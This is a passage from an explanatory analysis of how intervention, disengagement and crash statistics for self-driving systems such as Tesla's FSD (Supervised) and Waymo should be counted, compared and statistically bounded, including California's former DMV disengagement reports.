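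Extending a failed test also weakens it, even when the tester reports every mile. For example, suppose a company must show at 95% confidence that its system needs fewer than one intervention per 1,000 miles. It could pass by driving 2,996 miles with no interventions, 4,744 miles with one or 6,296 miles with two. If the company picks one of these distances beforehand, a system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If the company starts with the shortest distance and extends the test to the next after each failure, that chance rises to 9.4%. More extensions would raise it further.

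### From interventions to crashes

A clean crossing is much weaker evidence about crashes, because human drivers rarely crash on a trip of that length either. According to Tesla, people driving its cars manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, had 0.213 airbag-level crashes per million highway miles in 2025. At that rate, only about six in 10,000 drives of 2,732 miles would include such a crash.

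To show at 95% confidence that a system has a lower rate, its cars would have to drive about 14 million miles with no airbag-level crash. That is more than 5,000 crossings, or about 560 times the length of Moss's second streak. Even a better system would usually fail this test. Tesla reports 0.118 such crashes per million highway miles with FSD (Supervised). At that true rate, the cars would have only a 19% chance of covering 14 million miles without one. A practical test would have to allow some crashes, which would require many more miles.

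Tesla's testing in Europe shows how a large mileage figure can mislead. Its trained operators drove 993,940 miles with FSD (Supervised), and Tesla reports zero major or minor collisions "due to FSD performance". A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or similar restraint, and a minor collision is a less severe impact that still changes the car's speed by at least 8 kilometers per hour.

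Ordinary Tesla drivers would have had about 1.04 collisions on average over the same distance, and they would have had none about 35% of the time. The fleet drove about 550,000 miles on highways, where European customers driving manually with active safety features had 0.117 major and 0.500 minor collisions per million miles. Those rates give 0.34 expected collisions on highways, and the other three classes of road account for the rest of the 1.04.

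The European result therefore cannot show that FSD (Supervised) is safer than manual driving. The 95% upper bound on the FSD collision rate is one per 332,000 miles, nearly three times the manual rate. The European count also includes only collisions "due to FSD performance", while the manual rates include collisions regardless of who caused them.

Tesla's operators also drove about 1.95 million miles manually in Europe to collect training data, and the company lists no collisions for those miles either. At customers' collision rates, about 2.3 collisions would be expected, and the chance of having none would be only 10%. This weakly suggests that trained operators crash less than customers, or that Tesla counts their collisions differently. If either is true, the software accounts for less of the lack of collisions in the miles driven with it.

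### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Deaths are far rarer than airbag-level crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Their formula for a run without failures is another form of the zero-event bound. If R is the probability of completing one mile without a failure, then n miles without a failure give confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ that the car is at least that reliable. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death.

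Kalra and Paddock regarded this as a minimum, since real cars will have some failures. They also asked how many miles it would take to estimate a car's failure rate to within 20%, and how many to show that its rate was 20% below the human rate. For the second, they required an 80% chance that a car that really was 20% better would pass.

| Human benchmark, 2013 | Drive without a failure | Estimate the rate to within 20% | Show a rate 20% lower |
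|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 8.8 billion miles | 11 billion miles |
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 125 million miles | 161 million miles |
| 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles | 51 million miles | 65 million miles |

The closer a car's performance is to a human driver's, the more miles it takes to show a difference. Cars would have to drive 215 billion miles to show a death rate 5% lower than that of human drivers.

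The 275-million-mile figure also depends on the benchmark rate. In 2024, vehicles were involved in fatal crashes at a rate of one per 59 million miles driven. Against that rate, a fleet would need only about 177 million miles without a fatal crash.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone. In their example, a fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. The software engineer Derek Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects to the size of that fleet and calls the 400 years "just silly". He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, could cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

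Jones has a point, and real fleets have grown even faster. At the 2025 pace, Tesla owners would cover 8.8 billion miles on FSD (Supervised) in less than five years. But Kalra and Paddock asked whether a company could prove its cars safe before selling them, and a customer fleet drives its miles after the sale. A person also supervised the software in every Tesla, so those miles measure the safety of the two together.

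### Combining miles with earlier evidence

Engineers faced this problem long before self-driving cars. In 1990, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini submitted a paper about software so critical that it had to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this requirement had prompted the work. By the rule of three, showing such a rate from operation alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

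In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini approached the question with Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability based on existing evidence, called the prior, and updates it as new evidence arrives. In a message that Jones quotes, Strigini summarized their finding that the limited flying possible before a commercial aircraft was certified added almost nothing to the confidence engineers already had. He and Littlewood also argued that the other evidence then in use could not justify claims of ultrahigh dependability.

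Strigini and others have since applied this approach to cars. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that developers already have evidence about a car before it goes on the road, from simulations, design reviews and tests of its backup systems. However, a full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and engineers can rarely justify that much detail. When the data contain few or no failures, any details they make up can determine the result.

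Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues developed, requires much less. In their main example, engineers are 90% confident before road testing that a car has met its design goal of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, which is 100 times better than human drivers. The engineers want to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. They do not have to say how the remaining 10% of their belief is distributed over rates worse than the goal, because the method assumes the distribution that leaves them least confident after testing.

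If the car has had no deaths, the worst case puts the whole 10% at a rate just above the human one. A car only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to tell from a safe car, because it too will usually go a long way without a death. The calculation then compares just two possibilities:

1. The engineers start with odds of 9 to 1 that the car meets its goal. For 95% confidence, they need 19 to 1.
2. After n miles without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of e^(n × 1.079 × 10⁻⁸). The small number is the difference between the two death rates per mile.
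3. The factor has to reach 19 ÷ 9, or 2.11, which takes 69 million miles.

This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. If the engineers begin with only 10% confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the required distance rises to 476 million miles. With 50% confidence, it is about 273 million miles, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's. Most of the disagreement between the two methods is therefore about how much confidence is reasonable at the start.

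A strong prior needs strong evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of that evidence could come from simple safety systems that do not use machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can check these by conventional methods. Justifying 90% confidence in a large neural network on its own would be harder, and Tesla describes FSD (Supervised) as having a neural network at its core.

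The method also requires many more miles once deaths occur. In one example with 43 deaths, the engineers would need about 79 billion miles to show a rate 20% below the human rate, compared with about 5 billion in the classical calculation. With this prior, no number of miles can justify confidence in anything better than the original design goal.

The same arithmetic shows that a streak adds little evidence about fatal crashes. If engineers were 90% confident in a car before Moss's second streak, 25,000 miles without a death would raise their confidence to 90.002%.

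### Where the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the rate stays constant, miles are independent, the test roads represent the roads of interest, and the software does not change. Strigini accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly overconfident.

Rates change with conditions. Tesla reported 0.31 airbag-level crashes per million miles of manual highway driving with active safety features in the first quarter of 2024, and 0.17 in the third. Variation like this makes clean trips more common than the constant-rate formula predicts. Suppose half of all crossings take place in good conditions, with one intervention per 10,000 miles, and half in bad conditions, with one per 400. The average is about one per 770 miles, for which the formula predicts that 3% of crossings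 will be clean. The actual share would be 38%, nearly all of them in good conditions. Someone who applied the formula to one clean crossing would wrongly rule out rates above one per 912 miles, including the true average.

Tesla checked whether its daily crash counts fit the Poisson model, in which the variance of the counts equals their mean. For airbag-level highway crashes, the variance was 1.04 times the mean with FSD (Supervised) and 3.66 times the mean in manual driving with active safety features. Tesla used a different model where the variation was too large. The FSD result is weak evidence that the Poisson model fits, because there was less than one such crash every two days, and counts that low have a variance close to their mean almost regardless of how the crash rate varies. If the FSD rate had varied from day to day by the same proportion as the manual rate, the ratio would have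 been only about 1.16.

Miles are not independent either. A confusing construction zone may force a driver to intervene five times in ten minutes, and the car may then go thousands of miles without trouble. If interventions always came in groups of five, a system that averaged one per 1,000 miles would have one group per 5,000 miles. It would complete 58% of crossings without an intervention, compared with 6.5% if interventions were independent. The bound would then apply to how often groups occur, not to how often the driver has to intervene.

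A bound also applies only to the kinds of roads in the test. Nobody has published the exact mix for Moss's second streak, but suppose that 90% of it was on highways. The other 2,500 miles would rule out only city rates above one intervention per 835 miles, a bound ten times looser than the one for the whole streak. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly object to counting either miles or disengagements, because a company can accumulate miles without a disengagement on empty roads and not learn how its cars behave in heavy traffic.

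### Software updates

Miles driven before a software update may not count as evidence about the updated system. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing even one line of the planning software means starting the mileage count again, because the change could introduce a new failure. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, likewise write that a code change invalidates the statistical evidence. Both groups propose designs that would rely less on mileage, which gives them a reason to stress its weaknesses, but their reasoning is sound if miles are the only evidence.

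Most updates resemble the version before them, so some of what was learned about the old version should count toward the new one. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles from their example without a death. If engineers are certain that the new version is no more dangerous, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80% confident, about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

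That last result follows from the prior, though it seems absurd. The engineers started with 90% confidence that the old version met its design goal. About the new version, they assumed only that it was 80% likely to be no worse than the old one, and overcoming the remaining 20% doubt takes a great many miles. If they also had direct evidence that the new version met the goal, they could include it and drive fewer miles.

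Both of Moss's streaks included software updates. If his second streak had been split evenly between two versions, and miles on one couldn't count as evidence about the other, each version would have 12,500 miles and a bound of one intervention per 4,173 miles. FSD (Supervised) changes every few weeks or months, so a single driver can rarely build up a long record on one version, though a large fleet can do so within days.

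### What a long streak does rule out

A long streak is still informative despite these problems. A system that needed an intervention every 500 miles would have about 1 chance in 5 sextillion (a 5 followed by 21 zeros) of going 25,000 miles without one. No realistic number of unreported attempts or moderate change in the assumptions could make such a streak likely. Moss's second streak therefore rules out rates that high, at least for the roads, weather and patient drivers involved. It cannot show whether the system needs an intervention every 10,000 miles or every 100,000, a difference that would matter enormously with nobody at the wheel.

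Pooling many drives would reveal more, as long as the drivers registered every attempt beforehand. Suppose 20 owners register to cross the country on the same software version, and each continues to the other coast even after an intervention. Together they drive 54,640 miles and intervene six times. The best estimate is one intervention per 9,100 miles, and the 95% upper bound on the rate is one per 4,600. This bound is looser than the one Moss's 25,000 miles appear to give, but it would not need correcting for hidden failures. The six interventions would also give a 95% lower bound of about one per 20,900 miles. A streak without interventions cannot give such a bound, because it is always compatible with a system that never needs help.

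## How interventions are counted and classified by owners, testers and Tesla

Owners, testers and Tesla use different rules to count and classify interventions. The same takeover can be critical under one rule, minor under another and uncounted under a third. Pooling the results of 20 drivers therefore makes sense only if all 20 count the same events.

### Who started it, why, and what it prevented

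Either the driver or the car can end automated driving. If a driver keeps ignoring warnings to pay attention, a Tesla switches the system off for the rest of the trip, which the company calls a forced disengagement. Under rules from 2022, reproduced in Not Tesla App's *Statistics Overview*, a driver lost access to FSD after five of these, while Tesla described disengagements started by the driver as "expected". Forced disengagements also count against the driver in Tesla's *Safety Score*, a formula for predicting how often someone will crash. They reflect the driver's behavior more than the software's performance, so a count of "system disengagements" that mixes them with technical faults is hard to interpret.

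Test crews also plan some takeovers, for example to end a run. Others are unplanned but predictable. Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, describe a self-driving mail cart at the University of California San Diego whose safety driver often took over where the route passed between metal bollards with about 11 centimeters to spare on each side. A different route would have avoided those interventions without any change to the software.

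The usual reasons for an intervention are preference, comfort, navigation and danger. A driver who likes another lane better intervenes out of preference, and one who dislikes hard braking intervenes for comfort. Navigation covers wrong turns and closed roads. The reason depends on what the driver was thinking, so two people may give different reasons for the same intervention. For example, late braking can feel unpleasant to one driver and dangerous to another.

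Classifying interventions by consequence requires judging what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in, which nobody can observe. A driver who stops the car from running a red light on an empty street has prevented a traffic violation but probably not a crash, so whether the intervention counts as critical depends on the classification rule.

Tesla has used the term "necessary" intervention. In 2024 it announced a roughly threefold improvement in miles between necessary interventions for version 12.5.2, but Electrek pointed out that Tesla had never published a starting figure, so outsiders could not work out the actual rate. Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, has said that the target for unsupervised driving is as many miles per critical intervention as humans drive between collisions, which Electrek puts at 700,000. This standard is cautious because it counts every critical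 intervention as a prevented crash.

### Tesla's on-screen menu

Since 2023, Tesla drivers have been able to send a voice comment after taking over. Originally, they could ignore the prompt, which vanished after a few seconds. According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*, Tesla made an answer compulsory in late April 2026, with FSD version 14.3.2. The prompt now stays on the screen until the driver taps a reason or records a voice note.

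The first menu offered Preference, Comfort, Critical and Other. Tesla soon replaced Other with Navigation because drivers had no good way to report a bad route. The early menu was a large pop-up in the middle of the display that blocked the controls for navigation, climate and gear selection. A redesign at the start of May made it smaller and moved it lower, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026). The redesigned menu showed the question "Why did you intervene?" and the choices Navigation, Preference, Discomfort and Critical. Two weeks later, version 14.3.3 changed the choices to Navigation, Parking, Critical and Other, according to Electrek's *Tesla increases Actually Smart Summon speed by 33% in new FSD update* (2026).

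Drivers complained most that they couldn't answer that nothing was wrong. Wheelfront gives the example of an owner who takes over to back into the driveway, closer to the charger. TeslaMagz reports that many owners choose Preference in such cases, even when they are happy with the system. Others tap any option to clear the screen, or double-tap the microphone button to send an empty voice note. The prompt can also distract drivers, since it appears right after a takeover, when they may need to focus fully on the road.

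Random answers distort the count of the rarest category most. Suppose that 2 of every 100 takeovers are truly critical, and that drivers answer 20 of the 100 by tapping one of the four options at random. About 5 of those 20 answers will be Critical. The 80 honest answers will add about 1.6, bringing the total to 6.6, more than three times the true number. Tesla may be able to correct for this by checking the answers against data from the cars. Outsiders could not, even if Tesla published the totals.

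The May revision gave the owner backing into the driveway an accurate option to choose, but it also removed Preference and Discomfort. A driver who dislikes the car's braking now has to choose Other, as does anyone whose reason isn't listed, so counts of comfort-related interventions from before and after the change are not comparable.

### What resets the streak counter

Version 14.3.3 also added a counter to the car's main screen. Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6* (2026), a copy of Tesla's release notes, dates the release to May 17. In the notes, Tesla tells drivers they can now see how far they have traveled on FSD (Supervised) "without an intervention" and find their longest streak in the car's Self-Driving app. Some accounts date the counter to June and version 14.3.4, perhaps because the May release went first to a limited number of early-access owners. Earlier that spring, The Drive described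 a different "streaks" feature that tracked how often an owner used FSD.

Tesla does not define an intervention in the release notes, and other descriptions of the counter disagree:

| Source | What resets the counter |
|---|---|
| Electrek | The driver taking over |
| Richman | Touching the brakes or steering wheel |
| Tesla Oracle | Taking the wheel, braking, or accelerating for safety reasons |
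| BASENOR | A takeover while FSD is on, including a tap of the brake |

Richman does not mention the accelerator. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6)…* counts pressing it as an intervention, but only when the driver does so to escape a dangerous situation. That is unlikely to be the actual rule, because a pedal sensor cannot detect why the driver pressed the pedal. The release notes also do not specify whether the count restarts when a driver cancels the route or when the car switches FSD off by itself.

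The counter gives a takeover at a drive-through the same weight as one that saves a pedestrian. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Now Celebrating Drivers Who Rack Up Big FSD Milestones* notes that owners in gated communities often have to take over at the gate, which resets their count. Manual driving after FSD has finished does not reset it, a rule that BASENOR's *FSD V14.3.3 Now Tracks Your Intervention-Free Driving Stats* (2026) attributes to Omar Qazi, who gives the example of an owner parking in their own garage. A driver could therefore keep a long streak while manually driving the hardest part of every trip.

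Tesla has since added badges for streaks of 250, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 miles. When the counter appeared, Chuck Cook, an experienced FSD tester, warned that it could discourage drivers from intervening when they should.

### The FSD Community Tracker

Tesla has not published an intervention rate for its whole fleet. In its European safety dossier, Tesla mentions "disengagement rate improvements" and refers readers to another study in the same document, but that study covers only driver fatigue. Most publicly available figures come from a website run by Elias Martinez. The site depends on volunteers to report what happened and why, while the FSD Database collects mileage from owners' cars.

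In the FSD Community Tracker, a "disengagement" is a case where the driver had to steer, brake or accelerate, for example to avoid a rear-end collision after the car braked hard for no reason. The tracker uses "intervention" for lighter corrections that most other people would not count, such as tapping the accelerator or using the turn signal.

Volunteers classify a disengagement as critical if it involved a safety issue, such as when the driver had to avoid an accident or the car ran a red light or stop sign, drove on the wrong side of the road or did something else unsafe. Disengagements for wrong lanes, trouble merging or courtesy to other drivers are non-critical. By this rule, a disengagement for running a red light is critical even if the street is empty.

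The tracker became widely known in January 2025, when Elon Musk shared a chart of its data showing 724 highway miles per critical intervention on version 13.2, up from 85 on version 12.5. Musk wrote that "this is what exponential improvement looks like". Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*, noted that some of the 12.5 builds predated a fundamental change in Tesla's highway software. Counting only the builds after that change made the improvement look much steadier. Hetzner also reported that the figure for city driving was 40 miles, up from 21.

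By the time volunteers had logged almost twice as many miles on version 13, the highway figure had fallen to 624, and Electrek gave an overall figure of 489. These numbers do not fit well with Hetzner's city figure of 40, because the overall figure could then be 489 only if about 98% of the miles were on highways. The city figure may have come from very few miles, or it may have included less serious disengagements.

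Roth extracted records for 387 testers in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, the most detailed analysis of the newer data. For each major version before 14, the table shows the build with the most data.

| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
| 11.4.4 | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |
| All of version 14, to June 2026 | 1,950 |

The title refers to an apparent drop after version 14.1, which had peaked at 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement. Roth concludes that the peak came from a small sample, since only a few early-access drivers had the software and a single critical event can halve the figure. Earlier, in October 2025, Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* had put version 14 at only 732 miles per critical disengagement, after volunteers had driven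 a little over 4,000 miles. That figure rests on about six events, for which the 95% confidence interval runs from about one per 340 miles to one per 2,000. The data therefore gave little support to either the early disappointment or the later excitement.

Roth also tested whether inexperienced drivers had lowered the average when Tesla gave a free trial to all its newer cars in North America. Excluding testers with less than 50 miles changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by at most half a percentage point. But 50 miles is about one day's driving, so the filter could not have removed most of the newcomers.

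On version 14, 76% of testers' records contain no critical disengagement. Roth takes this as a sign of how reliable the software has become, but the percentage mostly reflects how little many volunteers drive. At one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles, 76% of testers would have none if each had driven about 535 miles.

A more basic problem is that the testers are volunteers. Roth describes them as experienced and motivated FSD users in North America, not a random sample. The 387 testers, some of whom reported only on older versions, amount to fewer than one in 1,000 of Tesla's nearly half a million active FSD subscribers. They may avoid situations they know the software handles badly, or they may report every fault because faults interest them. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The tracker is therefore better at showing large changes between versions than at measuring the rate for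 an ordinary owner, and the fivefold rise from version 13.2.9 to version 14 is probably too large to result only from how testers report.

Roth also compares the figure with crashes. Tesla reports one major crash per 5.3 million miles with FSD (Supervised), which implies about 2,700 critical disengagements per major crash. The crashes in Tesla's figure happened despite the driver, while the disengagements are cases where the driver stepped in, so the ratio does not mean that only one critical disengagement in 2,700 prevented a crash.

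### AMCI's road test

A trained crew that follows one rule avoids some of these problems. In 2024 AMCI Testing, an automotive testing company, drove a Tesla running FSD versions 12.5.1 and 12.5.3 for more than 1,000 miles on city streets, rural highways, mountain roads and freeways in Southern California. AMCI's drivers intervened more than 75 times, or about once every 13 miles. In one case the car ran a red light at night, and in another it crossed a double yellow line toward oncoming traffic.

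The tracker's volunteers had meanwhile driven about 2,500 miles on version 12.5.2. Electrek found that their reports averaged 17 miles per disengagement and 35 miles per critical disengagement. Professional testers and enthusiasts arrived at similar rates for similar software, which is some evidence that the tracker was not badly wrong at the time. Tesla has released two major versions of FSD since, so AMCI's result no longer describes the current software.

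### Tesla's fixed-route tests in Europe

Tesla ran a much larger test in 2025 to support its application for European approval. Between June and November, its trained drivers repeatedly drove set routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. Tesla chose the routes for their difficulty and says it had not trained FSD on any of them. Each encounter with a listed road feature, such as a roundabout, crosswalk or traffic light, counted as a separate test, which the car passed if it got through without a disengagement.

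Tesla's summary table contains 233,021 tests and 2,267 failures, a pass rate of 99.0%. The same page gives the length of each route and the number of times the drivers completed it, which makes it possible to work out failures per kilometer:

| City | Route length | Runs | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 56.8 km | 99 | 5,623 km |
| Barcelona | 34.3 km | 184 | 6,311 km |
| Rome | 30.5 km | 134 | 4,087 km |
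| Paris | 38.4 km | 105 | 4,032 km |
| Munich | 34.3 km | 57 | 1,955 km |
| Copenhagen | 27.6 km | 32 | 883 km |
| All | – | 611 | 22,892 km |

22,892 km ÷ 2,267 failures = 10.1 km per failed test, or about 6.3 miles

The pass rate and the distance between failures describe the same results, but they give very different impressions because the car faced about ten tests in every kilometer. At that rate, failing 1% of the tests means failing one every 10 kilometers. A typical run took about an hour and included nearly four failed tests.

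The number of failed tests can differ from the number of interventions, though. A junction with a traffic light and a crosswalk could count as three tests, and a single takeover there might fail all three. Some of Tesla's daytime results may reflect such overlap. In one group, school zones and yielding at sidewalks each have exactly 3 failures in 285 tests, and two kinds of bus-lane test each have 3 in 190. If the average takeover counted as three failed tests, the drivers took over about once every 30 kilometers. But Tesla counted only disengagements within its predefined scenarios, so the true rate would be higher if drivers also took over between them.

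Tesla also reports that none of the failures was "safety-critical". Its listed criteria define a failure as a disengagement needed for safe operation or to prevent a traffic violation, but elsewhere on the page Tesla counts any intervention by the safety driver as a failure. Under the narrower definition, a takeover could be needed for safe operation without being safety-critical, and the listed criteria do not specify the difference. The tracker's volunteers would presumably have classified at least some of these failures as critical, because one of their standard examples of a critical intervention is preventing the car from running a red light.

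The overall percentage also doesn't show where the car had trouble. Traffic lights account for 846 failures, more than a third of the total. The car failed about 7% of its tests at stop signs and 7% of the tests that required staying out of a bus lane, but only 8 of 18,749 tests at bus stops. Adding more bus stops to the routes would have raised the overall pass rate without improving the car's driving.

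The tests are still useful because they are repeatable. Tesla could run the same routes with each new version to see whether failures at traffic lights decline. But as Tesla acknowledges, the routes do not represent ordinary driving, so one failure per 10 kilometers is not an estimate of how often a European owner would have to intervene.

### Splitting the rate by road

Paz and colleagues proposed a more general way to show where interventions happen. Over the summer and fall of 2019, their mail cart covered 89.9 kilometers in automated mode, with the same safety driver handling every intervention. A logging device recorded the cart's position and whether automation was on. From these records they calculated two averages:

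mean distance between interventions = distance in automated mode ÷ interventions = 380 meters

mean time between interventions = time in automated mode ÷ interventions = 106 seconds

By the same calculations, the safety driver kept control for an average of 23 meters, or 12 seconds, per manual stretch. Unlike the percentage of automated miles, these averages distinguish a cart that needs many brief corrections from one that needs a person to drive for long periods.

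An intervention map of the campus shows how often the driver took over in each square of a grid. Each count was divided by the highest one to give a color scale from 0 to 1. The darkest squares clustered around intersections, construction sites and places with many pedestrians.

Dividing by the highest count does not correct for how often the cart passed through each square, so the map does not yet show which places are hardest. The cart made 24 trips to one college and 29 to another, so it covered any stretch shared by both routes 53 times. Ten interventions there would look worse on the map than eight on a stretch used for only 24 trips, although the cart needed help almost twice as often per trip on the second stretch.

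Paz and colleagues also sorted each part of a trip by road type: freeways, regular roads, "dynamic" roads such as alleys and pedestrian walkways, and private test roads. The two mail routes were of similar length, but dynamic roads made up 22% of one and 58% of the other. A single average for both would depend heavily on which college received more mail. On the same routes, the mean distance between interventions also fell from 414 meters in summer to 283 in fall, when students returned to campus.

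The same problem affects comparisons between Tesla's fleet and the tracker. In 2025 highways made up 63% of the miles that North American owners drove on FSD (Supervised) with Tesla's newer computer. In the tracker's data, according to Roth, about 62% of the miles are in cities. Taking Hetzner's figures at face value, with 724 miles per critical intervention on highways and 40 in cities, the same software would average:

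- 1 ÷ (0.63/724 + 0.37/40) = 99 miles with the fleet's mix of roads
- 1 ÷ (0.38/724 + 0.62/40) = 62 miles with the tracker's

If the true city figure was much higher than 40, as Electrek's overall number suggests, the gap would be smaller. With 624 miles on highways and 430 in cities, the averages would be about 535 and 489. The size of the correction depends on the city rate, so it can't be calculated from a single combined figure.

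The mix of roads also changes over time. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) finds that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 safety report to 42% in its October 2026 one. With Hetzner's figures, that shift alone would cut the average from 101 to 88 miles per critical intervention. A new version that was 10% better on both kinds of road would average only 97 and look slightly worse than the one it replaced.

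Distance is not always the best measure of exposure. A car that averages 60 miles between interventions goes an hour without one at 60 miles per hour, but four hours in traffic at 15. Paz and colleagues avoided having to choose between distance and time by reporting both.

### What a comparable figure must state

Two intervention rates are comparable only if both come with at least this information:

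- which events count, including presses of the accelerator, planned takeovers and disengagements started by the car
- who decides that an intervention was critical, and whether preventing a traffic violation is enough
- the number of interventions and the distance driven, not just the ratio between them
- both of those numbers for each type of road, with the weather and time of day if possible
- the software version, the car's computer and the dates
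- who supervised, and whether the figure includes every drive or only selected ones

Tesla's August 2026 figure of more than 25,000 miles between interventions leaves out most interventions. BASENOR puts the fleet's driving at 35 million miles a day. If the fleet averaged 25,000 miles between interventions of all kinds, owners using the system would together intervene only about 1,400 times a day. With half a million subscribers, that is one intervention a day for every 350 or so subscribers, including all takeovers at gates, drive-throughs and parking spaces.

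## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026, and what replaced them

For more than a decade, California required every company testing automated cars on its public roads to count disengagements under a common legal definition. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the results each year, and they became the best-known source of intervention rates. On April 28, 2026, the DMV adopted rules that ended the reports.

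### What companies had to report

The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reproduces the old definition of a disengagement. It was a deactivation of automated driving when the technology failed or when safe operation required the test driver to switch it off and "take immediate manual control". For driverless cars, the definition covered deactivations required for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

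California's legal definition of a disengagement did not cover a test driver taking over because the car had chosen an inconvenient lane. But the companies decided for themselves whether safety had required a takeover.

Even the California DMV described its rule in different ways. In its last annual announcement, it wrote that the driver had taken control because of a technology failure "or other concern". Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old requirement as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", which is much broader than the legal definition. A company following that description would have reported many takeovers that a company following the definition could leave out.

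The reporting duty applied to companies with permits to test with or without a driver in the car. Each annual report covered December to November and gave the miles driven in automated mode. For each disengagement, the company also stated the date, who or what had started it, the type of road and the cause.

### What the reports left out

Level 2 systems were exempt, so the reports did not cover driving by Tesla's customers. Tesla held a testing permit, and for 2016 it reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles. Those came from the company's own test cars and do not show what its customers experienced.

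A company with a deployment permit, which allows it to charge for rides, also did not have to report disengagements during commercial service. As a company moved from testing to carrying customers, the reports therefore covered less and less of its driving. According to the Assembly committee, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, including 32.3 million with passengers.

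The reports also left out miles driven in other states. Waymo drove 6.1 million supervised miles around Phoenix in 2019, about four times the California total it reported for that year. Simulated driving and tests on private roads were excluded too, so a company could find and fix a fault there without it appearing in the public figures.

### What the data showed

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, filed the longest useful series:

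| Reporting year | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (from September 2014) | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 352,545 | 63 | 5,596 |
| 2018 | 1,271,587 | 114 | 11,154 |
| 2019 | 1,454,137 | 110 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | 2,325,843 | 292 | 7,965 |

Waymo's average distance between disengagements grew 24-fold by 2020, then fell by almost three-quarters in 2021. Waymo was expanding its testing in San Francisco that year, and dense city streets give test drivers more reasons to take over, so the drop probably does not mean its software got worse. The earlier rise is too large to be an accident of counting, but the reports cannot show how much of it came from better software and how much from changes in the roads or in drivers' instructions.

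Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, used the first reports to study how quickly test drivers took control. At the time, companies had to report the time between the car's alert and the driver's takeover. The average was 0.83 seconds and varied little between companies. Reaction times lengthened as drivers covered more automated miles, which Dixit and colleagues interpreted as a sign of growing trust.

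In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), Banerjee, Jha and colleagues analyzed a larger sample, covering 144 vehicles, 1,116,605 automated miles, 5,328 disengagements and 42 crashes. They traced 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems that perceive the surroundings and decide what the car should do. The drivers' average reaction time was 0.85 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 80 feet.

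Both averages come from trained drivers who were expecting trouble, and the drivers' employers reported the times. Both averages also cover only responses to an alert. A driver who has to notice a mistake without an alert may need much longer.

In *Autonomous Vehicles' Disengagements* (2018), Favarò, Eurich and Nader examined trends in disengagements and their causes, using the reports from 2014 to 2017. They had to assemble their dataset from fragmented filings, because companies described similar events in different words and levels of detail. They considered this a flaw in the regulation as well as an obstacle to research.

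### The last annual report

The final report covers December 1, 2024, to November 30, 2025. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in that period, according to the DMV's announcement, which gives no breakdown by company. According to the Assembly committee, 4.192 million of those miles were driverless. By June 2026, 36 companies held permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six had received permits to test without a driver.

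The large driverless share makes an overall rate hard to interpret. A test driver can take over as a precaution, but a driverless car has no one in the driver's seat to do so. If a company moves half its testing to driverless cars, its disengagements per mile may fall sharply even if the software and roads stay the same.

### Why the figures could not rank companies

Journalists and companies often used the annual figures to rank developers, although the DMV cautioned against such comparisons. The differences at the top were sometimes small. In 2020 Waymo averaged 29,945 miles per disengagement, while Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, averaged 28,520, with 27 disengagements in 770,049 miles. Two more disengagements would have put Waymo behind Cruise.

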